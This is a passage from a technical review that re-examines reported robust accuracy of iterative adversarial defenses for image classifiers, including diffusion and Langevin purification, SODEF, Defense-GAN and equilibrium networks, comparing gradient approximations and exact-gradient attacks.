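The sample may also have been smaller than the stated 512 images. In Kang and colleagues' main comparisons with the adjoint attack, all nine DiffAttack results (six on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet) are whole multiples of 1/64. This would be very unlikely with 512 images, although some of their additional ImageNet results don't fit the pattern. If the sample was 64 images, the 46.88% has a margin of error of about 12 points.

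Du and colleagues ran DiffAttack on their own images and purified the attacked images again. Robust accuracy was 55.49% with one purification and 61.57% averaged over 50, compared with 42.75% for their exact-gradient APGD attack. Under the same scoring, it was 91.67% for the plain adjoint attack, although the percentages for that attack fit a sample of 60 images, not the 100 they list. So DiffAttack was much stronger than the plain adjoint attack, but its published figure overstated its strength.

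### The added loss

Kang and colleagues' reason for adding a loss was the depth of the unrolled defense. A hundred or more calls to a network with tens of layers make a graph thousands of layers deep, and a loss that applies only at the classifier might reach the input as a vanishing or exploding gradient. They considered placing classifiers along the denoising process, but a classifier trained on clean pictures gives poor gradients on noisy ones, and training one for every noise level would take too much computation. Their solution needs no classifier. Write $x_t$ for the noised image at time $t$ and $x'_t$ for the partly denoised image at the same noise level. The attack maximizes

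$$L_{\text{cls}} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_t\big[\alpha(t)\, d(x_t, x'_t)\big],$$

where $L_{\text{cls}}$ is the usual classification loss, $d$ is a distance, $\alpha(t)$ weights the sampled times and $\lambda = 1$. The second term pushes the denoising process away from the path that the noising process took.

They support the idea with a theorem. It bounds the total variation distance between the distributions of $x_t$ and $x'_t$ by an expression that grows with the denoising network's error, so a large distance should imply a large error. But the bound seems too loose to show this. It contains a constant that depends on the length of the score, the vector the network estimates, and for CIFAR-10 images at DiffPure's noise levels that length is well over 100. The right-hand side then exceeds 1 at every denoising step. Total variation distance never exceeds 1, so the inequality holds whether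 the network's error is large or small.

Kang and colleagues tried three values of $\lambda$ and got 54.69% at 0.1, 46.88% at 1 and 53.12% at 10. If the sample was 64 images, these results differ by at most five images. Even at $\lambda = 0.1$, a tenth of the chosen weight, DiffAttack did far better than the original adjoint attack, so its other changes may have mattered as much as the loss.

Kassis and colleagues reply that an attack with a correct gradient doesn't need the extra loss term and that the term can weaken the attack. Adding it to their exact gradient changed nothing for DiffPure under majority vote and lowered GDMP's accuracy by six images out of 256. On ImageNet, with DiffPure in front of the transformer classifier DeiT-S, it made the attack weaker, leaving accuracy at 42.21% instead of 32.81%.

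They also offer their own theorem, that the standard attack steers the whole purification process toward outputs the classifier gets wrong. They write the chance of misclassification as an average over the defense's noise and move the derivative inside the average, which is the same identity that justifies EOT. The theorem shows that the averaged gradient points in a direction that raises the chance of misclassification, but not how large or informative the gradient is, so it doesn't answer the worry about vanishing gradients. The attack results do answer it, because exact gradients with only the ordinary classification loss brought DiffPure down to between 42% and 48%, which would hardly be possible if the gradient had vanished.

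The added loss could still have helped DiffAttack by partly compensating for adjoint error. It also applies at early denoising steps, from which the gradient passes back through only a few steps to the input, so it accumulates less reconstruction error. This would explain why DiffAttack beat the plain adjoint attack by a wide margin, while the same loss added nothing when the gradient was exact. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation directly.

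Against purification with discrete steps, DiffAttack reduced accuracy to 54.69%, compared with 75.00% for BPDA. Du and colleagues measured 67.65% accuracy when they purified DiffAttack's images again, averaging over 50 runs, and 35.29% with their own attack. They argue that DiffAttack's code only approximates the gradient here too. The comparison changes both the loss and the gradient, so it can't separate their effects.

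### Randomness as an explanation

Liu and colleagues attribute the robustness of diffusion purification mainly to its randomness, which hides the classifier's weaknesses from an attacker. DiffHammer, by Wang and colleagues, favors random paths that share a weakness, based on the related idea that gradients from the other paths mislead the attack.

Kassis and colleagues object that the division between the two groups of paths isn't fixed, because an attack with correct gradients can make more of the paths vulnerable as it proceeds. In their majority-vote results, DiffHammer's selection made no real difference on DiffPure and weakened the attack on GDMP by 22 images. They dismiss the differences under the strict count as random variation. That seems premature for DiffPure, where 10.16% of images withstood DiffHammer and 17.19% withstood the ordinary attack, a difference of 18 images. An attack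 has good reason to focus on the most vulnerable paths when it needs only one failure, but not when it has to win a vote.

Lee and Kim's experiments give a rough idea of how much randomness during denoising helps the defense. They compared DDPM, which draws new noise at every denoising step, with DDIM, which draws none after the start. Both defenses used five steps, so the attack could differentiate through all of them. At DiffPure's noise level, DDPM kept 44.77% accuracy under attack and DDIM kept 37.15%, a difference of about 8 points. When Lee and Kim doubled the number of noising steps, the two were practically equal, at 50.43% for DDPM and 51.29% for DDIM. Both defenses still add the initial noise, which may matter more than the noise drawn during denoising.

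Randomness still hinders the attacker even with an exact gradient. To win a majority vote, the attacker has to find one perturbation that works for most noise draws, which is harder than finding one for a single known draw. Kassis and colleagues themselves attribute the accuracy that remains under majority vote to randomness. They disagree with Liu and colleagues mostly about how much accuracy remains.

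### GDMP

GDMP purifies a CIFAR-10 image four times in a row, with 36 guided denoising steps each time. Its designers reported 90.06% robust accuracy under an attack that ignored the purifier. The later results, again for WideResNet-28-10 and the 8/255 limit, are much lower.

| Evaluation | Attack | Gradient | Attack steps | EOT runs | Images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and Kim, 2023 | PGD | BPDA | 100 | 20 | 512 | 75.59% |
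| Lee and Kim, 2023 | PGD | 24-step surrogate | 200 | 20 | 512 | 24.06% |
| Kassis and colleagues, 2025 | AutoAttack | exact | 10 | 128 | 256 | 19.53% |

The surrogate kept all four rounds of purification but used six denoising steps in each. It lowered the BPDA result by more than 51 points, and the exact gradient lowered it by another 4.5 points.

Kassis and colleagues credit much of that last improvement to the guidance gradients, which they say every earlier attack had left out. The improvement is small enough to be chance, since the two results come from separate samples. It is also surprisingly small given that, by their measurements, leaving out the guidance paths causes an error more than 10,000 times the length of the correct gradient. If Lee and Kim's attack did leave out those paths, it still performed nearly as well.

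Attacks using the surrogate also revealed a design flaw that attacks using BPDA had missed. Lee and Kim tested the defense without guidance and with guidance based on either squared distance or SSIM.

| Guidance | Clean accuracy | BPDA | PGD with a surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.70% | 75.23% | 38.44% |
| Squared distance | 89.96% | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| SSIM | 93.75% | 74.02% | 6.88% |

Guidance made the defense better on clean images but much worse on attacked ones. This makes sense because the guiding image is the attacker's, so pulling the output toward it restores some of the perturbation. BPDA treats the purifier as the identity, so the attacker learns nothing about how the guidance responds to the input. Someone choosing among the three versions by their BPDA results would have picked guidance.

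Kassis and colleagues attribute to Liu and colleagues an evaluation that purifies the final image 20 times and counts any failure against the defense. Under this evaluation, GDMP scored 40.97% originally and 10.55% with the gradient repaired by Kassis and colleagues. The doubts about counting apply here as well.

### ImageNet

The usual limit for ImageNet is 4/255. Nie and colleagues' adjoint results, which Kang and colleagues reproduce, ranged from 41% to 44% depending on the classifier.

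| Classifier | Adjoint | DiffAttack | Surrogate (Lee and Kim) | Exact (Du and colleagues) | Exact, vote of eight (Kassis and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 40.93% | 28.13% | 38.71% | 24.00% | – |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 44.39% | 31.25% | – | 33.00% | 29.69% |
| DeiT-S | 43.18% | 32.81% | – | – | 32.81% |

The surrogate did badly on ImageNet, where Lee and Kim had enough memory for at most ten network calls per gradient, while the defense takes about 150 denoising steps. Their surrogate attack gave a result only two points below the adjoint result, which would have seemed to roughly confirm the original claim. The exact gradient, used by Du and colleagues, lowered it by another 15 points. Du and colleagues tested only 100 images, which gives a margin of error of about 8 points, and ran 50 attack steps to Lee and Kim's 20, but neither difference seems enough to explain the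 whole gap. The surrogate's accuracy depended on the graphics card's memory for these larger images, but not for CIFAR-10.

Kassis and colleagues also attacked GDMP paired with the DeiT-S classifier. Robust accuracy was 32.83% under a vote of eight purifications and 20.70% when a single misclassified purification counted as a failure.

### Other limits on the attacker

DiffPure's original result held up better when the limit applied to the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation. The standard limit on CIFAR-10 is 0.5, with color values scaled from 0 to 1. This is much tighter than 8/255 in the maximum norm, since spreading the perturbation evenly over the image changes each value by only 2.3 on a scale from 0 to 255. Nie and colleagues reported 78.58% robust accuracy with the adjoint method, and Lee and Kim's surrogate left 79.45%. Du and colleagues' exact gradient left 70.00% with one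 purification and 77.65% averaged over 50, although their version of the defense used slightly more noise. DiffAttack's 64.06% is the outlier, and it may come from the same small sample as its other results.

Very little robustness remains when the limit on the attack is a threshold on LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look to people, instead of a maximum change per pixel. Kassis and colleagues adapted a method for removing watermarks from images. It passes the image through a chain of filters that blend each pixel with its neighbors, and the attack learns separate filter weights for every pixel. The resulting changes are smooth, and DiffPure's noise hides them less well than it hides changes to individual pixels.

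With exact gradients and a majority vote over 128 purifications, this attack reduced DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 with WideResNet-70-16 to 3.13%, compared with 47.72% for AutoAttack under the 8/255 limit. The two attacks work under different constraints, so their results don't show which is stronger at a given perturbation size. On ImageNet, this attack reduced accuracy to 0% for all three classifiers tested. Putting an adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10 behind DiffPure did not help, as accuracy on CIFAR-10 still fell to 0.78%.

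## Langevin purification re-evaluated

In 2020, Hill and colleagues reported 54.90% robust accuracy for a defense that purifies every image with 1,500 Langevin steps. Six years later, a close copy of that defense had 6.08% robust accuracy against an attack with exact gradients. The copy differs from the original mainly in one small function inside the energy network, but that function determines whether the exact gradient contains any information about the purifier.

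### The original defense and its score

Hill and colleagues wanted to protect an ordinary classifier without retraining it. They placed an energy network $U$ with fewer than 700,000 parameters in front of a WideResNet-28-10, and trained both on clean images only. To purify an image, the defense repeats

$$x_{k+1} = x_k - \tfrac{\tau^2}{2}\nabla U(x_k) + \tau z_k, \qquad \tau = 0.01,$$

The defense repeats its Langevin update, which combines an energy gradient step with random noise, 1,500 times. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the noise alone would add up to a standard deviation of 0.39 over the whole run, so the energy gradient has to keep pulling the image back toward realistic pictures. Earlier energy networks did this poorly. With one of them, 1,500 steps lowered accuracy on clean images from 92.8% to 75.5%. Hill and colleagues trained theirs in two phases, the second with a slower optimizer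 that kept images realistic over long runs, and clean accuracy was 84.12%.

The defense purifies each image 150 times in parallel, averages the classifier's outputs and picks the class with the highest average. The attack was PGD with identity BPDA, averaged over 15 random runs, with 50 steps and five restarts on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Whenever the 15-run average gave a wrong label, the image was checked with 150 fresh purifications, and it counted as broken only if that average was wrong too. The defense's accuracy under this attack was 54.90%, compared with 45.8% for the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues and 56.43% for a later version of adversarial training.

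Hill and colleagues used BPDA because a preprocessing defense is difficult to differentiate, but they also doubted that the full gradient would help. They found that plain PGD on the classifier, ignoring the purifier, did as well as or much better than backpropagating through short Langevin runs, as designers of earlier Langevin defenses had done. They suspected that the second derivatives obfuscated the gradient.

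A further argument came from chaos theory. The maximal Lyapunov exponent measures how fast two nearby states drift apart, and a positive value means chaos. They measured a slightly positive exponent at the noise level their defense uses, and concluded that small changes to the attacked image grow too much for BPDA to make steady progress.

### A smooth version under the exact gradient

Du and colleagues trained a new energy network with the same structure but a smooth activation function, and attacked it with MEFA, their checkpointed attack. They used the 8/255 limit, 100 attack steps and 20 random runs per gradient. The table gives their results for 510 images, with each prediction averaged over 50 purifications.

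| Energy network | Gradient | Step size | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | BPDA | adaptive | 81.12% | 53.50% |
| Smooth | BPDA | adaptive | 84.51% | 55.10% |
| Smooth | BPDA | fixed | 84.51% | 49.80% |
| Smooth | exact | fixed | 84.51% | 6.08% |

The last two rows are the fair comparison, because only the gradient changed. BPDA left 254 of the 510 images correctly classified, and the exact gradient left 31 (6.08%). The exact gradient left the same percentage with APGD instead of PGD. When the Euclidean length of the perturbation was limited to 0.5, robust accuracy was 73.13% with BPDA and 41.76% with the exact gradient.

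Du and colleagues also compare the 6.08% with the original 54.90% and call their work the first full-gradient evaluation of this defense. That comparison changes the network as well as the attack, so 6.08% is not the robust accuracy of the model that Hill and colleagues released. When Du and colleagues attacked that model, they used BPDA and got 53.50%. Its true robust accuracy may be slightly lower, since the adaptive step size was five points weaker than the fixed one on the smooth network, and they give no fixed-step result for the original.

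Still, the smooth result undermines the argument from chaos. If 1,500 noisy steps made every gradient uninformative, the exact gradient would have failed too. (They did not measure the smooth network's Lyapunov exponent, so it may be less chaotic than the original.)

### Why the activation matters

The derivative of one Langevin step is

$$J_k = I - \tfrac{\tau^2}{2} H(x_k),$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the energy. Everything the attacker can learn about the purifier from the gradient comes through $H$.

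Hill and colleagues took their energy network from *Learning Non-Convergent Non-Persistent Short-Run MCMC Toward Energy-Based Model* (2019). It has five convolution layers, with a leaky ReLU after each of the first four. A leaky ReLU returns a positive input unchanged and multiplies a negative one by a small constant, so its graph is two straight lines that meet at zero. Convolutions are linear apart from a constant. As long as no unit in the network changes sign, the whole network is therefore a linear function of the image:

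$$U(x) = w \cdot x + c, \qquad \nabla U(x) = w, \qquad H(x) = 0 .$$

When a unit does change sign, $w$ and $c$ jump to new values, but $H$ is zero again on the other side. The images at which some unit is exactly zero make up a negligible set, and random noise will practically never land on it. So every $J_k$ is the identity, and

$$g_0 = g_K\, J_{K-1} \cdots J_0 = g_K ,$$

which is the gradient that identity BPDA uses. For the original defense, BPDA was not an approximation at all. An attacker who checkpointed all 1,500 steps would do far more work and get the same answer. This is why Du and colleagues trained a smooth network.

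They also offer a different explanation, that each leaky ReLU multiplies gradients by 0.05, so they nearly vanish after five layers. This would happen only if the input were negative at every layer, and it concerns the first derivative of the energy, whereas the attack depends on the second. Their smooth activation has an even smaller slope for negative inputs, 0.02, so if this explanation were right, the attack would be weaker on the smooth network.

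The smooth activation is

$$s(u) = (1-a)\,u + a\sqrt{u^2+e^2} - ae, \qquad a = 0.49,\; e = 0.01 .$$

It never differs by more than 0.005 from a leaky ReLU with slope 0.02. Its second derivative, though, is

$$s''(u) = \frac{a e^2}{(u^2+e^2)^{3/2}},$$

which is 49 at $u = 0$ and falls to about 0.05 at $u = 0.1$. The sharp corner has become a narrow bend, and the bend has a derivative that the attacker can use.

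How much this changes the gradient depends on the curvature of the energy. If the second derivative in some direction stays at $\lambda$, the whole run multiplies the gradient in that direction by

$$\big(1 - \tfrac{\tau^2}{2}\lambda\big)^{1500} \approx e^{-0.075\lambda}.$$

For a Gaussian energy, $\lambda$ is one over the variance of clean images. The purifier passes on 74% of a small change where clean images have a standard deviation of 0.5, but only about 0.05% where the standard deviation is 0.1. Unlike BPDA, the exact gradient of a smooth network accounts for this difference.

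### A correct derivative that misleads

The original purifier also erases changes, even though its derivative is the identity. A one-number example shows how both can be true. Let the energy be $U(x) = |x|$, which has a corner at zero, and leave out the noise. Each step moves the number 0.01 toward zero:

$$x_{k+1} = x_k - 0.01\,\mathrm{sign}(x_k).$$

If the process starts at 0.505, it reaches 0.005 after 50 steps and then alternates between −0.005 and 0.005. After 100 steps it is at 0.005, the same value it reaches after 100 steps from 0.705. The process has erased the difference of 0.2 between the starting points, yet the derivative of the output with respect to the input is 1 at both. Plotted against the starting value, the output is a sawtooth that rises with slope 1, and sudden drops cancel the rise. The derivative at a single point does not include these drops.

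Averaging over random runs doesn't fix this. EOT assumes that the average of the runs' gradients equals the gradient of their average output, which requires each run's output to change without jumps. With noise added to the example, the average output of a long run hardly depends on where the run started, so the gradient of that average is close to zero. But the gradient of each run is still 1, so EOT's average is also 1.

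The same problem affects the original defense. Its prediction is an average over many runs, so the attacker needs the gradient of that average. The exact gradients of individual runs don't provide it, no matter how many runs the attacker uses.

It also explains an oddity in the chaos measurement. If every Jacobian is the identity, an infinitesimal difference between two states stays the same size, so the Lyapunov exponent should be zero at any noise level. Hill and colleagues measured a positive value, presumably because they followed two states a small but finite distance apart, which sometimes land on opposite sides of a corner.

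### What would settle the original's robustness

The quickest test is a transfer attack. Du and colleagues saved their attacked images, so someone could purify those images with the original network and see how many it still classifies correctly. They report that scoring takes 27 seconds per image, so all 510 would take less than four hours. A large fall in accuracy would refute the original claim, but a small one would be less informative because the two networks come from separate training runs and may erase different patterns.

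A stronger test would run the defense unchanged but, in the backward pass, replace each leaky ReLU in the original network with a smooth version, keeping the trained weights. This is still BPDA, but the substitute is much closer to the defense than the identity is. For a leaky ReLU with slope 0.05, the value Du and colleagues give, the matching constant is $a = 0.475$. The attacker would need to experiment with the width $e$, because if it is too small, nearly all units will fall outside the bend and the gradient will again be close to the one from BPDA with the identity.

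The attacker could also estimate the curvature from differences. $H$ is symmetric, so the backward step needs only the product of $H$ with the incoming gradient. With $v$ the incoming gradient scaled to length 1,

$$Hv \approx \frac{\nabla U(x_k + \delta v) - \nabla U(x_k - \delta v)}{2\delta}.$$

If $\delta$ is large enough for some units to change sign between the two points, the result includes the jumps. This method requires two extra energy gradients per step and no second-derivative graph.

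Black-box attacks avoid derivatives altogether. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) recommends transfer attacks and several black-box attacks for defenses of this kind, including RayS, which needs only the predicted label. The difficulty is running time. Hill and colleagues needed 13 seconds to purify a batch of 100 images. At that rate, SPSA with 1,280 purifications per attack step would take almost three minutes per step, or 4.6 hours per image for 100 steps, which is practical for a few dozen images.

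The original paper includes one transfer attack, which used images made by PGD on the unprotected classifier, and robust accuracy was 78.91%. Those images were made without accounting for the purifier, so the result is weak evidence of how well an attack transferred from the smooth defense would work. Du and colleagues leave networks with non-smooth activations to future work.

Until someone publishes such a test, the original's robustness remains uncertain, but 54.90% looks far too high. The two networks have the same layout, nearly the same activation and, under the same BPDA attack, nearly the same robust accuracy (53.50% and 55.10%, a difference of eight images). It would be surprising if smoothing the activation had created the weakness found with the exact gradient.

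### ADP

ADP, the defense of Yoon and colleagues, takes far fewer steps. It adds Gaussian noise once, with a standard deviation of 0.25, about eight times the attacker's limit. It then follows a score network $s$ without any further noise:

$$x_0 = x + \varepsilon, \qquad x_t = x_{t-1} + \alpha_{t-1}\, s(x_{t-1}).$$

The defense chooses each step size $\alpha$ by calling the network a second time at a nearby point, and it averages the classifier's outputs over ten purifications.

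Lee and Kim say purification takes up to eight steps, while Croce and colleagues say ten. Either way, one purification calls the network at most 20 times. That is few enough for ordinary backpropagation if the attacker processes the random runs one at a time, so memory was not the obstacle. Yoon and colleagues were worried about obfuscated gradients and list a full-gradient attack, but they report no result for ADP under it.

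Corners in the activation function would be much less of a problem here than in the energy-based defense. A score network outputs the update direction directly, so the Jacobian of a step contains the network's first derivative, which is not zero even if the network is piecewise linear.

These are the main results on CIFAR-10 under the 8/255 limit:

| Evaluation | Attack | Gradient | Attack steps | Random runs | Robust accuracy |
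|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoon and colleagues, 2021 | PGD | BPDA | 100 | 15 | 69.71% |
| Yoon and colleagues, 2021 | SPSA | estimated from outputs | – | – | 80.80% |
| Croce and colleagues, 2022 | APGD | exact | 10 | 200 | 33.7% |
| Lee and Kim, 2023 | PGD | BPDA | 100 | 20 | 66.91% |
| Lee and Kim, 2023 | PGD | exact | 200 | 20 | 33.48% |
| Lee and Kim, 2023 | AutoAttack | exact | 100 | 20 | 59.53% |

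The two groups that differentiated through the purifier got results within a quarter of a point of each other, although one used many random runs and few steps and the other used few runs and many steps. Croce and colleagues point out that BPDA was unnecessary because the defense consists only of passes through networks that software can differentiate.

AutoAttack did much worse with the same exact gradient. Its main component is APGD, which worked well for Croce and colleagues with ten times as many random runs. As with DiffPure, noisy loss values and the choice of which attacked image to save may explain the difference.

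Without the initial noise, the gradient-free attack SPSA lowered the accuracy of ADP, the Langevin defense, to 47.6%. Yoon and colleagues presented the noise as a remedy for this weakness, and with it, accuracy under SPSA was 80.80%, only about five points below clean accuracy. But the exact gradient later lowered the noisy version's accuracy to about 33%, which shows that much of the apparent gain came from noise that hampered SPSA's estimates. The failure of a gradient-free attack on a randomized defense is evidence of robustness only if the attack uses enough runs at each point, or the same noise at both points it compares.

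ADP does offer some protection. Croce and colleagues measured 0% robust accuracy for the classifier alone, so purification protects about a third of the images. It also made classification 176 times slower in their tests.

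## Defenses that solve equations, optimize or use feedback

Image purifiers fill a graphics card's memory because every step runs a large network. Many other iterative defenses do less work per step or take far fewer steps, so an attacker could often have used ordinary backpropagation on them. Their designers still overestimated their robustness, in one case by more than 50 points, but seldom because of memory limits. Equilibrium networks come closest to an exception, because their standard gradient is designed to save memory.

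### SODEF

*Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks* (Kang, Ding and colleagues, 2021; not the group behind DiffAttack) proposed SODEF, which adds a small differential equation near the end of a classifier. An ordinary network without its last layer turns the image into a feature vector $z(0)$. The equation $dz/dt = f(z)$ then moves that vector for a time $T$, and a fixed linear layer reads the label from $z(T)$. Training pushes the Jacobian of $f$ toward large negative diagonal entries, which makes the real parts of its eigenvalues negative. As a result, small differences between feature vectors near a resting point of the equation shrink toward zero over time.

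In their main test, they took the feature extractor from a classifier trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training, and set $T$ to 5. They ran all four parts of AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, including FAB, which searches for the smallest change that alters the label, and Square, a black-box attack that tries random square patches.

| Attack | Classifier alone | With SODEF |
|---|---|---|
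| APGD, usual loss | 56.08% | 70.90% |
| APGD, targeted | 53.70% | 64.15% |
| FAB | 54.18% | 82.92% |
| Square | 59.12% | 62.21% |
| AutoAttack (all four) | 53.69% | 57.76% |

Square was the weakest of the four attacks on the classifier alone but the strongest on SODEF, which is a warning sign of gradient masking.

Lee and Kim report that SODEF's code used the adjoint method. When they backpropagated directly through the solver instead, accuracy under AutoAttack was 49.28%, which turned a gain of four points into a loss of more than four. Their other two figures match the original table to two decimal places, so Lee and Kim probably copied them, and the comparison may mix different samples of images.

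Croce and colleagues reached a similar conclusion without differentiating the equation. They ran APGD on the TRADES classifier and gave the resulting images to SODEF, which classified 52.2% of 1,000 images correctly, compared with 53.9% for the classifier alone. SODEF's original evaluation also included a transfer attack, but it used AutoAttack, which returns the original image when it fails to fool the classifier, so most of the transferred images were clean. With a larger classifier, SODEF's accuracy under attack fell from the reported 71.28% to 64.20%, below the 66.56% that the classifier achieved without SODEF.

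The adjoint method can't have been needed to fit the computation in memory here. The TRADES feature vector has 640 values, or 2.6 kilobytes, and $f$ consists of two fully connected layers, so the graph for a thousand evaluations should take only megabytes.

The adjoint method also works particularly badly for such a strongly contracting equation. If a direction shrinks at a rate of 2 per unit of time, the backward solve magnifies a single-precision rounding error of $6 \times 10^{-8}$ to about 0.01 over six units and 0.5 over eight.

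Another experiment by Kang and colleagues may show this happening. They put SODEF behind a normally trained CIFAR-10 classifier, limited the Euclidean length of the perturbation to 0.5, and varied $T$. Between $T = 6$ and $T = 8$, accuracy under APGD jumped from 12.59% to 92.41%, while accuracy under Square barely changed, from 80.62% to 80.86%. The gradient seems to have stopped working. The exact gradient might also become too small to use at these values of $T$, so a transfer attack from the $T = 5$ version would be a useful check. Neither Croce and colleagues nor Lee and Kim report results for these longer runs.

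### Masking in other neural ODEs

Kang and colleagues considered whether SODEF's equation masks the gradient. PGD run directly on SODEF left it with 55.59% accuracy, but PGD images made against a plain network without an equation left it with 34%. They suggested obfuscated gradients as a possible reason, then repeated the comparison on a smaller version of SODEF. There the direct attack was stronger, leaving 29.2% accuracy, while two transfer attacks left 43.9% and 51.3%. They concluded that the equation did not mask the gradient.

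But the smaller version used a linear equation, $dz/dt = -CC^\top z$, whose Jacobian is the same at every state, so this comparison couldn't detect reconstruction error. The check on Gaussian data for DiffPure had the same limitation.

They cite *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2020) for the idea of masking. That paper studies a different kind of stability, in which the linearized network preserves the size of a small difference instead of shrinking it. Reversing such an equation shouldn't amplify errors much, so any masking probably has another source.

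The solver's step-size control is a likely cause of gradient masking. Yang, Pang and Liu (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models*, attribute masking in adversarially trained neural ODEs to adaptive solvers with a large error tolerance. An adaptive solver accepts any step whose estimated error is small enough, so its output contains a small error that can change quickly as the input changes. If the error changes by 0.001 over an input distance of 0.001, it changes the slope by about 1. The derivative of the executed program is then correct but locally misleading. An attacker could compute gradients with a tighter tolerance and test the resulting images on the original solver.

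### Defense-GAN

Some defenses run an optimizer on every input. Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, trained a generator $G$, a network that turns a short code $z$ into a realistic image. To classify an image $x$, the defense looks for the code whose output is closest to it:

$$z_{k+1} = z_k - \eta\,\nabla_z \|G(z_k) - x\|_2^2 .$$

It takes 200 such steps from each of ten random starting codes and passes the best reconstruction to the classifier.

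The starting code doesn't depend on the image, so the attacker's influence enters only through the loop, at every step, like the guidance in GDMP. With $g_k$ the gradient with respect to $z_k$, $J_G$ the Jacobian of the generator and $H_k$ the second derivatives of the squared distance, the exact gradient is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x} = \sum_{k} 2\eta\, g_{k+1}\, J_G(z_k)^\top, \qquad g_k = g_{k+1}\,(I - \eta H_k).$$

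The codes are short and the images are small (28 by 28 pixels), so memory was not an obstacle. Samangouei and colleagues attacked the unrolled loop themselves, using FGSM on MNIST with a limit of 0.3 on the change to each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 steps in the loop, one classifier's accuracy fell only from 99.7% to 98.8%. With 25 steps, it fell to 94.7%. They concluded that a longer loop makes the defense more robust to gradient attacks.

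Their black-box results suggest a worse gradient instead. Under the same limit, FGSM images made against a substitute network left the same classifier with 91% to 93% accuracy. The black-box attack also beat the white-box attack on the other three MNIST classifiers.

Athalye and colleagues saw another warning sign when an attack with no limit on the perturbation fooled the most vulnerable classifier only 30% of the time and the strongest less than 5%. They suspected that unrolling the descent breaks the gradients, and looked for ways to avoid the loop.

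Their search among the generator's own outputs, described earlier, differentiates $G$ only once per attack step. It found an adversarial example for every image, with a mean distortion of 0.0027, compared with 0.0019 for the unprotected classifier. Those images didn't fool the real defense, but BPDA lowered the defense's accuracy to 55%.

Attacks using the approximation found far more adversarial examples than attacks using the gradient of the whole loop, though the attacks also differed in other ways. This is the clearest case here of the full gradient working poorly for an attack.

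### Other optimizers that run on each input

Croce and colleagues re-evaluated nine defenses that adapt to each input, including SODEF and ADP. The table lists the other seven. All results are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, except those for closed-loop control, which they tested at 2/255.

| Defense | Work done on each input | Gradient or attack used | Reported | Re-measured | Classifier alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
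| ATLD+ | 1 step to satisfy a discriminator | exact | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% |
| SOAP | 5 steps at each of 11 strengths | average over intermediate images | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| Closed-loop control | 5 steps correcting activations | corrections treated as constants | about 50% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| HD | 20 steps raising the loss over all classes | BPDA on a 5-step version, and transfer | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
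| AID-purifier | 10 steps to satisfy a discriminator | BPDA | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| Contrastive reversal | 40 steps on a self-supervised loss | BPDA | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| Anti-adversary | 2 steps raising confidence | none (label-only attack) | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |

Only ATLD+ and ADP were attacked with gradients through the inner loop. ATLD+ takes a single optimization step and uses a discriminator, a network that tells clean images from attacked ones. The only change to the code was to let gradients flow through that step. For ADP, Croce and colleagues left out the rule that sets the step size, and including it didn't improve the attack.

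They approximated the other gradients in ways that suited each defense. For SOAP, they averaged the classifier's gradients over all the images produced during purification instead of only the last one. This pushes all of them toward misclassification. They ran the attack for 1,000 iterations.

The designers of closed-loop control, a defense that adds corrections to the network's activations, had argued that differentiating their optimization was too difficult. Croce and colleagues computed the corrections, held them fixed, and differentiated the last forward pass. Their gradient was incomplete because the corrections depend on the input, but it was good enough to break the defense. On a model they trained themselves, accuracy fell from 34.5% under the designers' attack to 9.5% under PGD and 5.6% under APGD.

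For some of these defenses, an exact gradient might add nothing to BPDA. HD, for example, purifies an image with PGD. If each step uses only the sign of a gradient, as PGD usually does under a maximum-norm limit, a tiny change to the input almost never changes the step. The derivative of the whole loop is then the identity, as BPDA assumes, except at clipped pixels. The original Langevin defense had the same property for a different reason.

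Croce and colleagues give two general reasons for using BPDA: some operations have no useful derivative, and gradients can vanish or explode over many iterations. In one case, a hardware limit affected the defense they tested rather than the gradient. Contrastive reversal processes 512 images together on several GPUs, and they cut the batch to 50 to fit on one GPU, which may have weakened the defense slightly.

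Five of the nine defenses started from a classifier that was already robust, and none of the five improved it.

### DISCO

DISCO uses a network, rather than an optimizer, to estimate the original color of each pixel from local features, then classifies the restored image. Lee and Kim list DISCO's robust accuracy as 47.18% under BPDA and 0.00% under AutoAttack with direct gradients.

DISCO seems to have survived because it was evaluated with BPDA, an approximation, but there is only weak evidence that BPDA was chosen to save memory. Lee and Kim list DISCO among the defenses that relied on BPDA because of memory, but elsewhere they attribute the same choice to worries about gradient obfuscation. Memory did not require BPDA, since Lee and Kim differentiated through all of DISCO without shortening it, which they couldn't do for DiffPure on the same kind of hardware.

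### Equilibrium networks

An equilibrium network applies a single layer $f$ over and over until its internal state stops changing. The final state $z^*$ satisfies

$$z^* = f(z^*; x).$$

A small change to the input $x$ moves $z^*$, and the equation has to remain true. Differentiating both sides, with $J = \partial f/\partial z$ at $z^*$, gives

$$\frac{dz^*}{dx} = J\,\frac{dz^*}{dx} + \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{dz^*}{dx} = (I - J)^{-1}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}.$$

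The gradient of the loss is therefore

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x} = u\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}, \qquad u = \frac{\partial L}{\partial z^*}\,(I - J)^{-1}.$$

Nobody has to build the inverse. The row vector $u$ satisfies $u = uJ + \partial L/\partial z^*$, so software can find it by repeating that update or with a faster equation solver. Each update multiplies $u$ by $J$, which takes one backward pass through the same layer at the same state. Memory holds the graph of a single evaluation of $f$, and none of the states that led to $z^*$ appear in the formula. If the powers of $J$ shrink to zero, then

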